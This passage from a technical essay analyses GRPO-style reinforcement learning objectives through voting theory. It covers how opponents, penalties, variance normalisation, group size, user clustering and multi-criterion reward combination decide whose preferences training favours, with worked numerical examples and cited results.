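*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) proves that the two methods are nevertheless different, using four answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. In a group of only the first two, their advantages are +1 and −1, a difference of 2. In a group of all four, the difference falls to about 0.9, and the second answer's advantage becomes positive. In DPO, the update on a pair doesn't depend on which other answers are present. Both papers are right about the mathematics, but the difference matters more for whose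 preferences count, because the people who assemble a DPO dataset choose the comparison answers once, while in GRPO the policy generates new ones at every step.

### An electorate whose winner depends on the opponents

Suppose a population ranks three answers as follows.

| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 55% | a, b, c |
| 5% | b, a, c |
| 30% | b, c, a |
| 10% | c, b, a |

Answer a beats b by 55% to 45% (a margin of 0.10) and c by 60% to 40% (0.20), so a is the Condorcet winner. Answer b beats c by 90% to 10% (0.80).

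Suppose a pairwise judge picks winners as a random member of this population would, and the policy starts by giving each answer a third of the time. Each answer then meets a copy of itself in a third of its contests, and ties. The expected advantage of a is (0.10 + 0.20)/3 = 0.10, and that of b is (−0.10 + 0.80)/3 = 0.233. Training favours b because a third of its contests are against c, which it beats by a much larger margin than a does.

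But c loses probability fastest. If z is the probability of c, a's expected advantage exceeds b's by 0.1 − 0.7z, so a has the higher expected advantage once z falls below one seventh. The table follows a simplified form of training without a penalty. Each round multiplies each answer's probability by e raised to its expected advantage, then rescales the three probabilities to sum to one.

| Round | Share of a | Share of b | Share of c | Expected advantage of a | Expected advantage of b |
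|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.100 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 38.2% | 46.5% | 15.2% | 0.077 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 40.6% | 49.8% | 9.6% | 0.069 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 45.6% | 50.9% | 3.6% | 0.058 | −0.017 |
| 7 | 50.6% | 48.1% | 1.3% | 0.051 | −0.040 |
| 50 | 98.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.001 | −0.099 |

Nobody in the population has changed their mind. Answer b led because it did best against c, and it lost the lead when the policy nearly stopped giving c.

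A penalty can stop this process early. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often, the stationary formula from the previous section puts b ahead when β is above 9/28 (about 0.32) and a ahead when it is below. At β = 1 the shares of a, b and c are 37%, 39% and 24%. At β = 0.04 they are 81%, 15% and 4%. A strong penalty keeps c common enough for b, the broadly acceptable answer, to win. Under a weak penalty c becomes rare, and the 55% majority decides between a and b. So β, which developers usually tune for stability, can also determine which voting rule GRPO resembles.

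*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same dependence in Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO that learns from comparisons between sampled answers. It proves that no single distribution of opponents, fixed in advance, gives the Condorcet winner the highest probability in every population that has one. But for each such population some distribution does, and the proof constructs it by giving more weight to the answers people prefer. GRPO's opponents also shift toward those answers during training.

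They also identify a condition under which every distribution of opponents produces the same ranking. For any three answers in order of majority preference, the majority for the first over the third must be at least as large as both the majority for the first over the second and the majority for the second over the third. Preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula for training reward models, meet this condition. The electorate above does not, since 60% prefer a to c but 90% prefer b to c. How much the opponents matter therefore depends on how often real preferences violate the condition.

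### Nash learning and the maximal lottery

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind made contests between a model's own answers the explicit goal of training. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each earns the probability that people prefer its answer, less a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Training looks for the Nash equilibrium, a policy that does as well as possible against itself. Vojnovic and Yun show that in groups of two, GRPO's reward term is the same as the one in this game, apart from constants that don't affect the result. The equilibrium satisfies

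π(o) proportional to π_ref(o) · exp(B(o)/β)

where B(o) is the answer's Borda score against π itself. This is RLHF's formula with a score that depends on the policy in place of a fixed reward. GRPO's usual penalty replaces the exponential with the fraction derived in the previous section.

The game can handle preferences that a single score can't. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that most theoretical work assumes people's preferences are transitive, although cycles may occur. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent majority preferences only if they contain no cycle. It also shows that if people's rankings follow a particular random model, cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. Real users may agree with each other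 more than they would under that model.

When the penalty is very small, GRPO with a pairwise judge has the same target as Nash learning. The previous section showed that a stationary policy keeps every expected advantage below β, and in groups of two that advantage is an average margin over the policy. As β approaches zero, no answer or mixture of answers can beat the policy on average, which makes the policy a maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves the corresponding result for the game without a penalty: the policy with the best guaranteed win rate is a maximal lottery.

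The argument requires that the starting model give every answer some probability, that the judge reproduce the population's choices, and that the penalty be small but nonzero. If the penalty is zero, a policy that always answers c is stationary even though 90% of people prefer b, because c is compared only with itself and always ties.

Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, note that the maximal lottery is unique whenever the number of voters is odd. In the electorate above, the Condorcet winner a gets all the probability, even though 45% of voters prefer b to a. Liu and colleagues say Nash learning can preserve minority preferences because it mixes several answers when there is no Condorcet winner. But mixing preserves a variety of answers, which helps a minority of users only if one of those answers is the one they prefer.

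The maximal lottery can also be very sensitive to who is voting. *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies it as a way of ranking language models, and one of the paper's examples also applies to answers. In one group, option 1 beats options 2 and 3, and option 2 beats option 3. In the other group, 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. All the margins are 0.6. If the first group makes up 51% of the population, the maximal lottery always picks option 1. If it makes up 49%, the lottery gives options 1 and 3 about 49.5% each and option 2 the remaining 1%. A small change in whom the judge represents can therefore change about half of the model's answers.

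### Why training may circle its target

When majorities form a cycle, GRPO may not settle on the maximal lottery even if that is its target. In the cyclic version of the election with five voters, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the maximal lottery gives them probabilities of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. If the policy produces A too often, C does well against it and becomes more common. B then gains because it beats C, and as B becomes common, A gains because it beats B.

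In the simplified training used for the table, with very small steps and no penalty, this continues forever. Write x_A, x_B and x_C for the three probabilities. The quantity

0.6 log x_A + 0.2 log x_B + 0.2 log x_C

never changes, because its rate of change is the maximal lottery's average margin over the policy, which is zero in this election. The quantity is largest at the maximal lottery itself, so a policy that starts anywhere else circles it without getting closer. With steps of ordinary size the quantity falls at every step, and the circles widen until the policy gives almost nothing but one answer for long stretches, then switches to another. Over many small-step circles, the average of the policies does match the maximal lottery, but developers release a model from one point on the circle.

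A penalty pulls the policy inwards, towards a stationary policy, with a strength proportional to β. The stationary policy is close to the maximal lottery only when β is small, but a small β can't stop the circling unless the steps are also small. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for repeated rounds of their method. With large updates and opponents drawn mostly from the current policy, cyclic preferences can produce lasting oscillations, and strongly ordered preferences can make the policy collapse onto extreme solutions. Experiments on real preference data were consistent with their theory. Munos and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the penalty at a fixed positive strength and using an algorithm that converges to the resulting equilibrium.

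### When the samples vote

In the cases so far, the samples are candidates and someone else judges them. Test-Time Reinforcement Learning makes them voters as well. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on test questions without using the correct answers. For each question the model produced 64 answers, each counted as a vote for its own final result, and a program treated the most common result as correct. GRPO then trained the model on 32 of the answers, with a reward of 1 for those that matched this result and 0 for the rest. The paper calls the rule majority voting, but it is plurality voting, since the winner doesn't need more than half of the votes.

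Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, where training with the correct answers did little better. Its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Another model, Mistral-Nemo, fell from 0.8% to zero on the AIME. The method also helped less on harder questions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 45 percentage points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 17 on the hardest.

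Zuo and colleagues explain why the method can work even when the vote is usually wrong. On the AIME, the vote initially chose the right result only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The wrong answers were so scattered that the most common result received just 16.6% of the votes. Even when that result was wrong, most of the other wrong answers correctly received a 0. But the 92% figure makes the rewards look better than they are, because whenever the vote is wrong, every answer that training makes more likely is also wrong, and any right answer in the group is marked as a mistake.

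Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. With 64 votes, the most common wrong answer wins about five times in six. Training then makes it more common, so it wins the next vote more easily. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop. Samples from one model tend to share its mistakes, whereas the mistakes of 64 different people might cancel out. The loop can still break if training on other questions improves the model's reasoning, because the model uses the same parameters for every question. That probably helps to explain why Zuo and colleagues' models ended up more accurate than their own initial votes.

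Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, found that this kind of training often improves a model at first and then ruins it. As accuracy fell, each batch of questions produced fewer different final answers, until the model gave the same answer to every question and every vote was unanimous. Ye and colleagues argue that this happens because training can raise agreement just by making popular answer tokens more likely, without improving the reasoning before them.

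The proposed fix, OM-GRPO, excludes the final answer's tokens from the update, so that training can change only the reasoning. It also replaces the all-or-nothing reward with each answer's share of the vote. To gather more votes with little compute, it prompts the model with pairs of its own solutions for a short final answer. The table gives average scores over nine tests.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | OM-GRPO | Correct answers |
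|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.96 | 32.64 | 35.19 | 35.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.01 | 30.92 | 31.21 | 31.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.48 | 41.42 | 43.25 | 43.90 |

For methods that collapsed late in training, Ye and colleagues report scores from the best version of the model earlier in the run. Finding that version requires questions with known answers, which someone training without answers may not have, so the majority-vote scores are optimistic. The protection against concentration comes mainly from leaving the answer tokens alone. Vote shares would not prevent it by themselves, because a result with an above-average share still gains.

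Other repairs from 2026 change the vote itself. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses external tools to check the votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* rewards a result only when agreement is strong, and narrows the search by marking some results as wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses the whole distribution of results, because keeping only the winner discards information about the rest. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* still found no formal account of when such votes can be trusted.

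All of these repairs assume there is a correct answer for the vote to find. If the question is whether to tell a friend that you dislike her fiancé, the vote can only identify the advice the model already gives most often. Training would then make the model give that advice consistently, and no user would have taken part in the decision.

### What cancels out and what doesn't

The case for the opponents' importance faces a serious mathematical objection. If each answer has a fixed reward, the opponents have no effect on the expected update of the mean-only version. Apart from a constant factor, that update is the average of

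(r(o) − r̄) × gradient of log π(o)

over answers drawn from the policy, where r̄ is the policy's expected reward. The term with r̄ averages to zero, because probabilities always sum to one, and what remains is the gradient of the expected reward. The group mean makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

The reversal in the electorate then can't happen. Suppose a reward model learned the initial scores, 0.233 for b, 0.10 for a and −0.333 for c, and kept them fixed. Answer b would stay 0.133 ahead of a no matter how rarely the policy gave c, and training would end with b. The objection also applies to standard GRPO in one common case. Wu and colleagues show that in groups of two with rewards of 0 or 1, a right answer has an expected advantage of 1 − p and a wrong one has −p, the same as in the mean-only version with a large group.

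In other cases, dividing by the standard deviation keeps some of the opponents' influence. When rewards are fixed, it changes only the size of the gap between two answers, but when rewards vary between users, it can also change which answer ranks higher. Suppose every user scores a compromise answer 5 out of 10, while 45% of users give a bolder answer 10 and the other 55% give it 2. If a random user scores each sample, the bolder answer has the higher average, 5.6 against 5, so the mean-only version favours it. Standard GRPO in groups of two favours the compromise because it wins 55% of the comparisons.

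The objection fails when the reward depends on the group, as it does with a pairwise judge or a vote among samples. A score that consists of wins against other samples still depends on those samples after the mean is subtracted. If the judge gives the winner of each pair 1 and the loser 0, the mean-only advantages are +½ and −½. Every expected advantage in the electorate is then half as large, and *a* still overtakes *b* once the policy's probability of producing *c* is close to zero.

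## The view that normalisation decides how much each prompt and user counts

The first two accounts treat each prompt as a separate election. But training on every prompt updates the same parameters, so a change that helps one user can harm another. The third account treats the users behind the prompts as the voters, and dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation determines how much each user's vote counts.

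### Giving every voter an equal say

If one voter scores answers from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 1, adding up their scores lets the first decide almost everything. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) study the rule of that name, which corrects this by rescaling each person's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1 before adding. Arrow's theorem proves that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Dhillon and Mertens weaken those conditions, chiefly by letting the outcome depend on how strongly people prefer one option to another, and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets the weaker conditions.

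In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) equalise the variance, or equivalently the standard deviation, instead of the range. They ask how to give several people, or several moral theories, an "equal say" in a decision. They define equal say formally in two ways, and tentatively favour variance because it is the only measure of spread that follows from reasonable assumptions under both definitions.

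Standard GRPO uses the same formula, scaling the rewards in every untied group to a standard deviation of 1. Both papers predate GRPO, so this parallel is an inference from the formulas. When rewards are 0 or 1, relative utilitarianism leaves their scale unchanged because they already run from 0 to 1, and the mean-only version of GRPO does the same. Variance normalisation stretches them by an amount that depends on how many answers pass. In a group of 16, the gap between the advantages of a right and a wrong answer is 2 if eight answers pass and 4.13 if only one does. In the mean-only version, the gap is 1 in both cases.

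The parallel is weakest for tied groups. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave an indifferent voter's scores unchanged, because someone with no preference between the options loses nothing by having no influence. In GRPO, a group can also tie because the model serves the user so badly that every sampled answer is unacceptable, even though the user is far from indifferent. If the model gives an acceptable answer 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight contain only unacceptable answers, and the rewards in those groups have no effect on the update.

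The equal say is also per prompt rather than per person. Even after rescaling, a user with ten prompts in the training data casts ten ballots, and a minority of users that supplies 5% of the prompts casts 5% of the ballots.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish narrow methods, which rescale scores within each decision, from broad methods, which rescale them across all the decisions a voter might face. GRPO is narrow because it rescales rewards separately for each prompt. A question about a comma can therefore count as much as one about a dose of medicine, even if the reward differences are much larger for the second. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer broad methods, partly because any narrow method can choose A over B, B over C and C over A when each pair is decided separately. With two options and equally weighted voters, rescaling gives every voter the same gap between the options,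 so the decision becomes a majority vote, and majority votes can produce such cycles.

### What GRPO adds up across prompts

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives the objective that these rescaled ballots add up to when rewards are 0 or 1. The derivation leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

As the previous section showed, the mean-only update follows the gradient of the expected reward, which for 0/1 rewards is the pass rate p. In a large group the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it turns the expected update into

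(gradient of p) / √(p(1 − p))

The derivative of 2·arcsin(√p) with respect to p is exactly 1/√(p(1 − p)). By the chain rule, then, the update for one prompt is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p), and training on many prompts increases

sum over prompts of 2·arcsin(√p)

The arcsine function rises from 0 at p = 0 to π at p = 1 and is steepest near both ends. Raising a pass rate from 2% to 10% adds 0.36 to the arcsine sum, while raising one from 50% to 58% adds 0.16. The mean-only version increases the sum of the pass rates themselves, so both improvements count the same.

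Davis and Recht place other training rules in the same family. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation makes the objective approximately the log-odds of a right answer. Rejection sampling, which trains only on the right answers, makes it approximately the logarithm of p. The weights in the table show how fast each objective rises as the pass rate increases.

| Method | Objective for each prompt | Weight at p = 0.02 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.98 |
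|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-only version | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard GRPO | 2·arcsin(√p) | 7.1 | 2 | 7.1 |
| Division by the variance | log(p/(1 − p)) | 51 | 4 | 51 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 50 | 2 | 1.02 |

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself, and aren't sure why the arcsine would be a good choice. Bay and Yearick note that statisticians have long used the arcsine because it makes the noise in an observed proportion about equal at every value. In *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026), Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues therefore measure pass rates by ψ = arcsin(√p) instead of p. On this scale every prompt has the same weight in large groups, which gives "equal say" a definite meaning for GRPO.

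Okonkwo and colleagues also prove that the choice of prompts changes the objective. If training mostly samples prompts near a target pass rate, GRPO approximately maximises the number of prompts whose pass rate is above that target. Their sampler does this and moves the target towards harder prompts as far as it can without producing many more tied groups. It raised GRPO's average accuracy on six mathematics tests by 2.8 to 2.9 percentage points. If a sampler like this were applied to people's preferences, it would act as a rule about who may vote, because it would seldom pick users whose requests the model almost always fails.

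### Over-weighted or suppressed

Two criticisms of GRPO's normalisation seem opposed, but both papers' formulas are correct and describe different quantities. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* criticises the division by the standard deviation for giving too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues at Apple (2026) argue that the normalisation suppresses users whose pass rates are very high or very low.

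Standard GRPO gives a prompt with pass rate p a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)) per unit of pass rate. The prompt's signal, meaning how strongly it affects the model's update, is this weight multiplied by how easily the pass rate moves. If we describe the policy by the log-odds of a right answer, a small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which is very little when p is near 0 or 1. The signal is therefore √(p(1 − p)) for standard GRPO and p(1 − p) for the mean-only version, which has a weight of 1.

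| Pass rate | Weight, standard GRPO | Weight, mean-only | Signal, standard GRPO | Signal, mean-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.02 | 7.14 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

In standard GRPO, a prompt with a 2% pass rate has 3.6 times the weight of a prompt with a 50% pass rate, whereas a plain sum of pass rates would weight them equally. The harder prompt still pushes on the model less, with only 28% of the easier one's signal. Without the division by the standard deviation, it would have only 8%. Wang and colleagues are therefore wrong to blame the normalisation, which reduces the suppression they describe.

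The weight is a better guide than the signal to whose preferences count, because it is the rate at which training trades one user's pass rate for another's. Suppose a parameter change would raise the harder prompt's pass rate by one percentage point and lower the easier prompt's. Standard GRPO favours the change if the easier prompt's pass rate falls by less than 3.6 points, while the mean-only version favours it only if the fall is less than one point. The signal matters more for speed, because it determines which prompts move the model most at a given moment.

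This rule gives a prompt that the model answers correctly 98% of the time the same weight as one it answers correctly 2% of the time, so it does not prioritise the worst-off. A low pass rate also does not identify a minority user. Someone with rare tastes may ask for things the model does well, and the model may usually fail at a request that millions of people make.

Bay and Yearick measured the effect on the same mathematics problems they used to count tied groups, with pass rates from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the large-group limit, problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% supply 24.7% of the total signal under standard GRPO and 13.9% under the mean-only version. For problems with pass rates between 40% and 60%, the shares are 17.5% and 22.8%, respectively.

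They also simulated training on 6,000 prompts, giving each prompt a separate one-parameter model. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start had an average pass rate of 99% with standard GRPO and 88% with the mean-only version. Some of that difference may come from step size, because the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards is never more than one half, so dividing by it at least doubles every update. The prompts share no parameters, so none can gain at another's expense, and the result shows only how fast each one improves.

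### How small groups change the weights

In groups of ordinary size, hard prompts get much less extra weight than the arcsine formula implies. The largest advantage in a group of eight is √7, or about 2.65, whereas the formula gives a right answer an advantage of 7 when the pass rate is 2%. Tied groups reduce the signal further. The exact formula for finite groups gives the 2% prompt the following weight relative to the 50% prompt.

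| Group size | Weight at p = 0.02 relative to p = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.39 |
| 16 | 1.86 |
| 64 | 2.96 |
| Very large | 3.57 |

For groups of two, this is the match with the mean-only version noted in the previous section. Group size, which developers choose mainly based on how much compute it takes, therefore also affects how training weighs one user against another. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a pass rate of 50% needs 11 answers to reach 95% of its large-group signal, while a prompt with a pass rate of 5% needs 69.

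Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, describe a related distortion in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Such a group has at least one right answer, so on a hard prompt its mean tends to be higher than the true pass rate. With a pass rate of 10% and groups of eight, the mean of a mixed group averages 17.6%. Relative to the true pass rate, the mean-only advantage should be 0.9 for a right answer and −0.1 for a wrong one, but in mixed groups it averages 0.79 and −0.17. When the pass rate is below 1/G, the estimated advantage is too low in every mixed group. The errors are reversed for easy prompts.

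The mean-only version doesn't give hard prompts too little weight overall because, as Yang and colleagues point out, its estimate is unbiased if tied groups count too. At a pass rate of 10%, about 43% of groups tie and contribute nothing. Averaging those zeros with the mixed groups gives a right answer an average advantage of 0.7875 and a wrong one −0.0875, which are exactly seven-eighths of 0.9 and −0.1. The same factor applies at every pass rate, so it only changes the effective step size, and the prompts keep their relative weights. Standard GRPO does underweight hard prompts. Yang and colleagues prove that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias, and the table shows how much weight these prompts lose.

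Their correction compares each group's pass rate with a running estimate of the model's overall pass rate. On prompts harder than usual, it strengthens updates from right answers and weakens those from wrong ones, and on easier prompts it does the reverse. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 46.5% to 48.7% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 49.6% to 52.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. On the harder problems in MATH-500, the smaller model gained 3.4 points.

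Yang and colleagues describe the correction as a way to learn more from hard prompts and exploit easy ones less. Under Davis and Recht's method of deriving weights, however, if the running estimate is 50% and groups are large, the correction adds weight to both very hard and very easy prompts, as division by the standard deviation already does. It multiplies the weight of a prompt solved 2% of the time by about 1.6, and does the same for a prompt solved 98% of the time, because wrong answers to easy prompts now count for more.

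### When the model can't tell two groups of users apart

If the model can satisfy every user, all the objectives in the table of methods have the same best policy, with every pass rate at 100%. The best policies can differ only when serving one user better means serving another worse, most clearly when people send the same prompt but want opposite answers.

Suppose 60% of users want a blunt reply to a question and 40% want a gentle one, and nothing in the prompt shows which kind of user is asking. One user scores each group of answers, giving 1 to the preferred kind of reply and 0 to the other. If the model is blunt with probability x, its pass rate is x for the first group of users and 1 − x for the second. For an objective h, training then maximises

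0.6·h(x) + 0.4·h(1 − x)

For the mean-only version, h(x) = x and the total is 0.4 + 0.2x. The total rises until x = 1, so the model is always blunt.

The arcsine objective gives the same result. Since 2·arcsin(√(1 − x)) equals π − 2·arcsin(√x), the total is

0.4π + 0.2 × 2·arcsin(√x)

which also rises until x = 1. As the minority's pass rate falls, its weight increases, but the majority's weight increases by the same amount, because the arcsine treats 2% and 98% alike. The majority's advantage in numbers therefore decides the outcome at every value of x. Finite groups don't change this, since their weights are symmetrical too. Standard GRPO in fact pushes harder towards the end. When the model is already blunt 98% of the time, the remaining push towards bluntness is about seven times as strong as in the mean-only version with the same step size.

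With a logarithmic objective, the total is 0.6·log(x) + 0.4·log(1 − x). Setting its derivative to zero gives

0.6/x = 0.4/(1 − x)

so x = 0.6, and the model gives the two replies in proportion to the number of users who want them. The logarithm achieves this because its weight, 1/p, grows without limit for the group that is losing but not for the group that is winning. At x = 0.98 the majority pulls with a force of 0.6/0.98, or about 0.61, and the minority with 0.4/0.02, or 20.

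Rejection sampling follows the logarithm exactly only if it keeps sampling until it has a set number of right answers. Davis and Recht also give the objective for a fixed number of samples. In this example, its best policy is always blunt with one sample per prompt, blunt 80% of the time with two, and blunt about 60.4% of the time with eight.

Proportional answers satisfy fewer users on average. A model that is always blunt gives 60% of users what they want, while the 60/40 mixture satisfies the majority 60% of the time and the minority 40% of the time, for an average of 52%. Under the mixture, no user can rely on getting the reply they prefer. A developer who wants to serve both groups would do better to make the reply depend on who is asking, which removes the conflict. But where the conflict remains, equalising the spread of everyone's scores does not protect the smaller group.

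### Normalising by user cluster

Wang and colleagues try to protect such users by changing the comparison. Their method, P-GRPO, sorts users into clusters and keeps a running mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c of all the rewards that each cluster has produced. An answer's advantage is then

(r − μ_c) / σ_c

In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms, this replaces a narrow method with a broader one, because the scale now comes from many prompts.

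The main test used MovieLens-1M, a collection of about a million film ratings from 6,040 users. The prompt gave a user's age range, gender, occupation and viewing history, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had to choose which of four films the user watched next. Most of the reward was for choosing correctly, and a small part was for using the required format. An algorithm sorted the users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation. The table includes several variants that help show where the gain comes from.

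| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.719 | 0.125 |
| Cluster statistics from the current batch only | 0.737 | 0.112 |
| P-GRPO with one cluster | 0.730 | 0.101 |
| P-GRPO with random cluster labels | 0.720 | 0.184 |
| P-GRPO with ten clusters | 0.757 | 0.113 |

P-GRPO raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7% and reduced the gap from 12.5 to 11.3 percentage points. The paper's text also gives 63.8% and 65.8% for what appears to be the same comparison, which would make the gain 2.0 points instead of 3.8.

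The other three tests rewarded similarity to a reference text. The model wrote music reviews in the style of seven invented characters, Goodreads book reviews, or descriptions of the next song a listener would play. Its score for word overlap rose from 0.608 to 0.627 on the music reviews, from 0.608 to 0.614 on the book reviews and from 0.434 to 0.465 on the song descriptions. Two judge models preferred P-GRPO's book reviews 67% to 75% of the time, depending on the judge and its instructions, but its song descriptions only 50% to 56% of the time.

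Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a majority whose rewards average about 0.8 and a minority whose rewards average about 0.3. With a shared baseline, even good answers for the minority would look like failures. But each group in GRPO contains answers to one prompt from one user, so GRPO already compares answers for a minority user only with each other.

The proposed correction also disappears in the paper's own numerical example. Wang and colleagues rewrite their advantage as

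(σ_G/σ_c) × (GRPO's advantage) + (μ_G − μ_c)/σ_c

where μ_G and σ_G are the mean and standard deviation within the group. Their example has three clusters with pass rates of 90%, 10% and 50%. If every prompt in a cluster has the same pass rate, then in large groups μ_G approaches μ_c and σ_G approaches σ_c. The first factor becomes 1, the second term becomes 0, and what remains is GRPO's advantage. The signals from the three clusters stay as unequal as before.

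P-GRPO does change the update when pass rates vary within a cluster. The running mean cancels out of the expected update, as any fixed baseline does, so a prompt contributes the gradient of its pass rate divided by σ_c. Within a cluster, this is the mean-only version, which gives prompts with extreme pass rates less signal than standard GRPO does. In a cluster with an average pass rate of 50%, a prompt with a pass rate of 2% has a signal of 0.04, compared with 0.14 under standard GRPO in large groups. Each cluster's weight is 1/σ_c. For two clusters with pass rates of 65% and 78%, about as far apart as the best- and worst-served clusters under GRPO, the weights would be 2.10 and 2.41, a small difference that favours the cluster the model already serves better.

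Tied groups probably explain part of the gain. Under P-GRPO, a group of eight right answers has a positive advantage and a group of eight wrong ones a negative advantage, so the model learns from both. The one-cluster version has this benefit without using any information about users, and it scored 1.1 points above GRPO. Dividing users into ten real clusters added another 2.7 points. Real clusters may estimate a prompt's difficulty better, which would make the updates less noisy, but the experiments don't separate this from an effect of the users' preferences. On Goodreads, Wang and colleagues clustered reviews by star rating, so the clusters are not groups of people.

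The evidence for greater fairness is weaker. The gap was smaller with one cluster than with ten. Wang and colleagues say that random labels reduce P-GRPO to a single running average, which is what one cluster gives, yet the gap was 18.4 points with random labels and 10.1 with one cluster. If both figures refer to the same clusters, a fall from 12.5 to 11.3 is well within the variation between runs. The worst-served cluster also may not be the smallest, so a narrower gap alone would not show that minority users had gained.

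The choice of clusters also affects users' weights. Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, gives an example for relative utilitarianism. One voter puts x first and y last, a second is indifferent, and a third puts y first and x last. Counting all three together gives a tie. If the first two form a district, the district takes on the first voter's preference with the weight of two people, so x wins. Pairing the second voter with the third makes y win. Mori proves that, with three or more options, no rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and respects unanimous preferences can avoid this dependence on districts.

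P-GRPO's scale depends on which users share a cluster, although the method is not a two-stage election. If a cluster with a pass rate of 50% gains an equal number of prompts from users whom the model always satisfies, its pass rate rises to 75% and its standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.433. The original members' weight then rises from 2 to 2.31, although their rewards do not change. Wang and colleagues tried between one and 50 clusters on MovieLens. Accuracy ranged from 73.0% to 76.1%, and the gap was smallest with 20 clusters (6.9 points) and largest with 50 (26.9 points).

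## When several scores are combined, the order of normalising and adding matters

Developers often score each answer on several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, or correctness and length, and combine the scores into a single reward. The criteria then act as the voters, the sampled answers as the candidates and the scores as the ballots. The voting rule depends on whether training adds the scores before or after normalising them.

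### Two orders, two winners

Standard GRPO adds first. It sums each answer's scores into a total and then normalises the totals in the usual way.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, reverse the order. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) normalises each criterion k within the group and then adds:

S_i = sum over criteria k of (r_k,i − mean(r_k)) / std(r_k)

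Finally, it normalises these sums over the whole batch, meaning all the groups that share one update. The sums in each group already add up to zero, so this last step only multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number. It can't change which answer comes out ahead. (GDPO is also short for Group Distributional Preference Optimization, an unrelated method from *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) that matches a model to the spread of opinions in a group of people.)

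Suppose a group contains three answers, with helpfulness scored out of 10 and harmlessness out of 1.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total | Advantage, adding first | Sum, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.26 | −0.41 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.19 | −0.18 |

Adding the scores before normalising favours the third answer, which is the most helpful and the most harmful. Normalising each score first favours the second, a compromise that gives up half the helpfulness and almost none of the harmlessness. It also gives the third answer a negative advantage, so training makes that answer less likely.

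The third answer's win depends on the scale used for harmlessness. If harmlessness were also scored out of 10, the totals would be 10, 14 and 10, and adding first would pick the compromise too. Normalising first gives the same result with either scale.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed normalising each score separately, without the batch step. The paper proves that when scores are uncorrelated and groups are large, adding them before normalising gives each score an influence proportional to its standard deviation. For two scores with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations with the final advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalising each score before adding makes both correlations 0.71.

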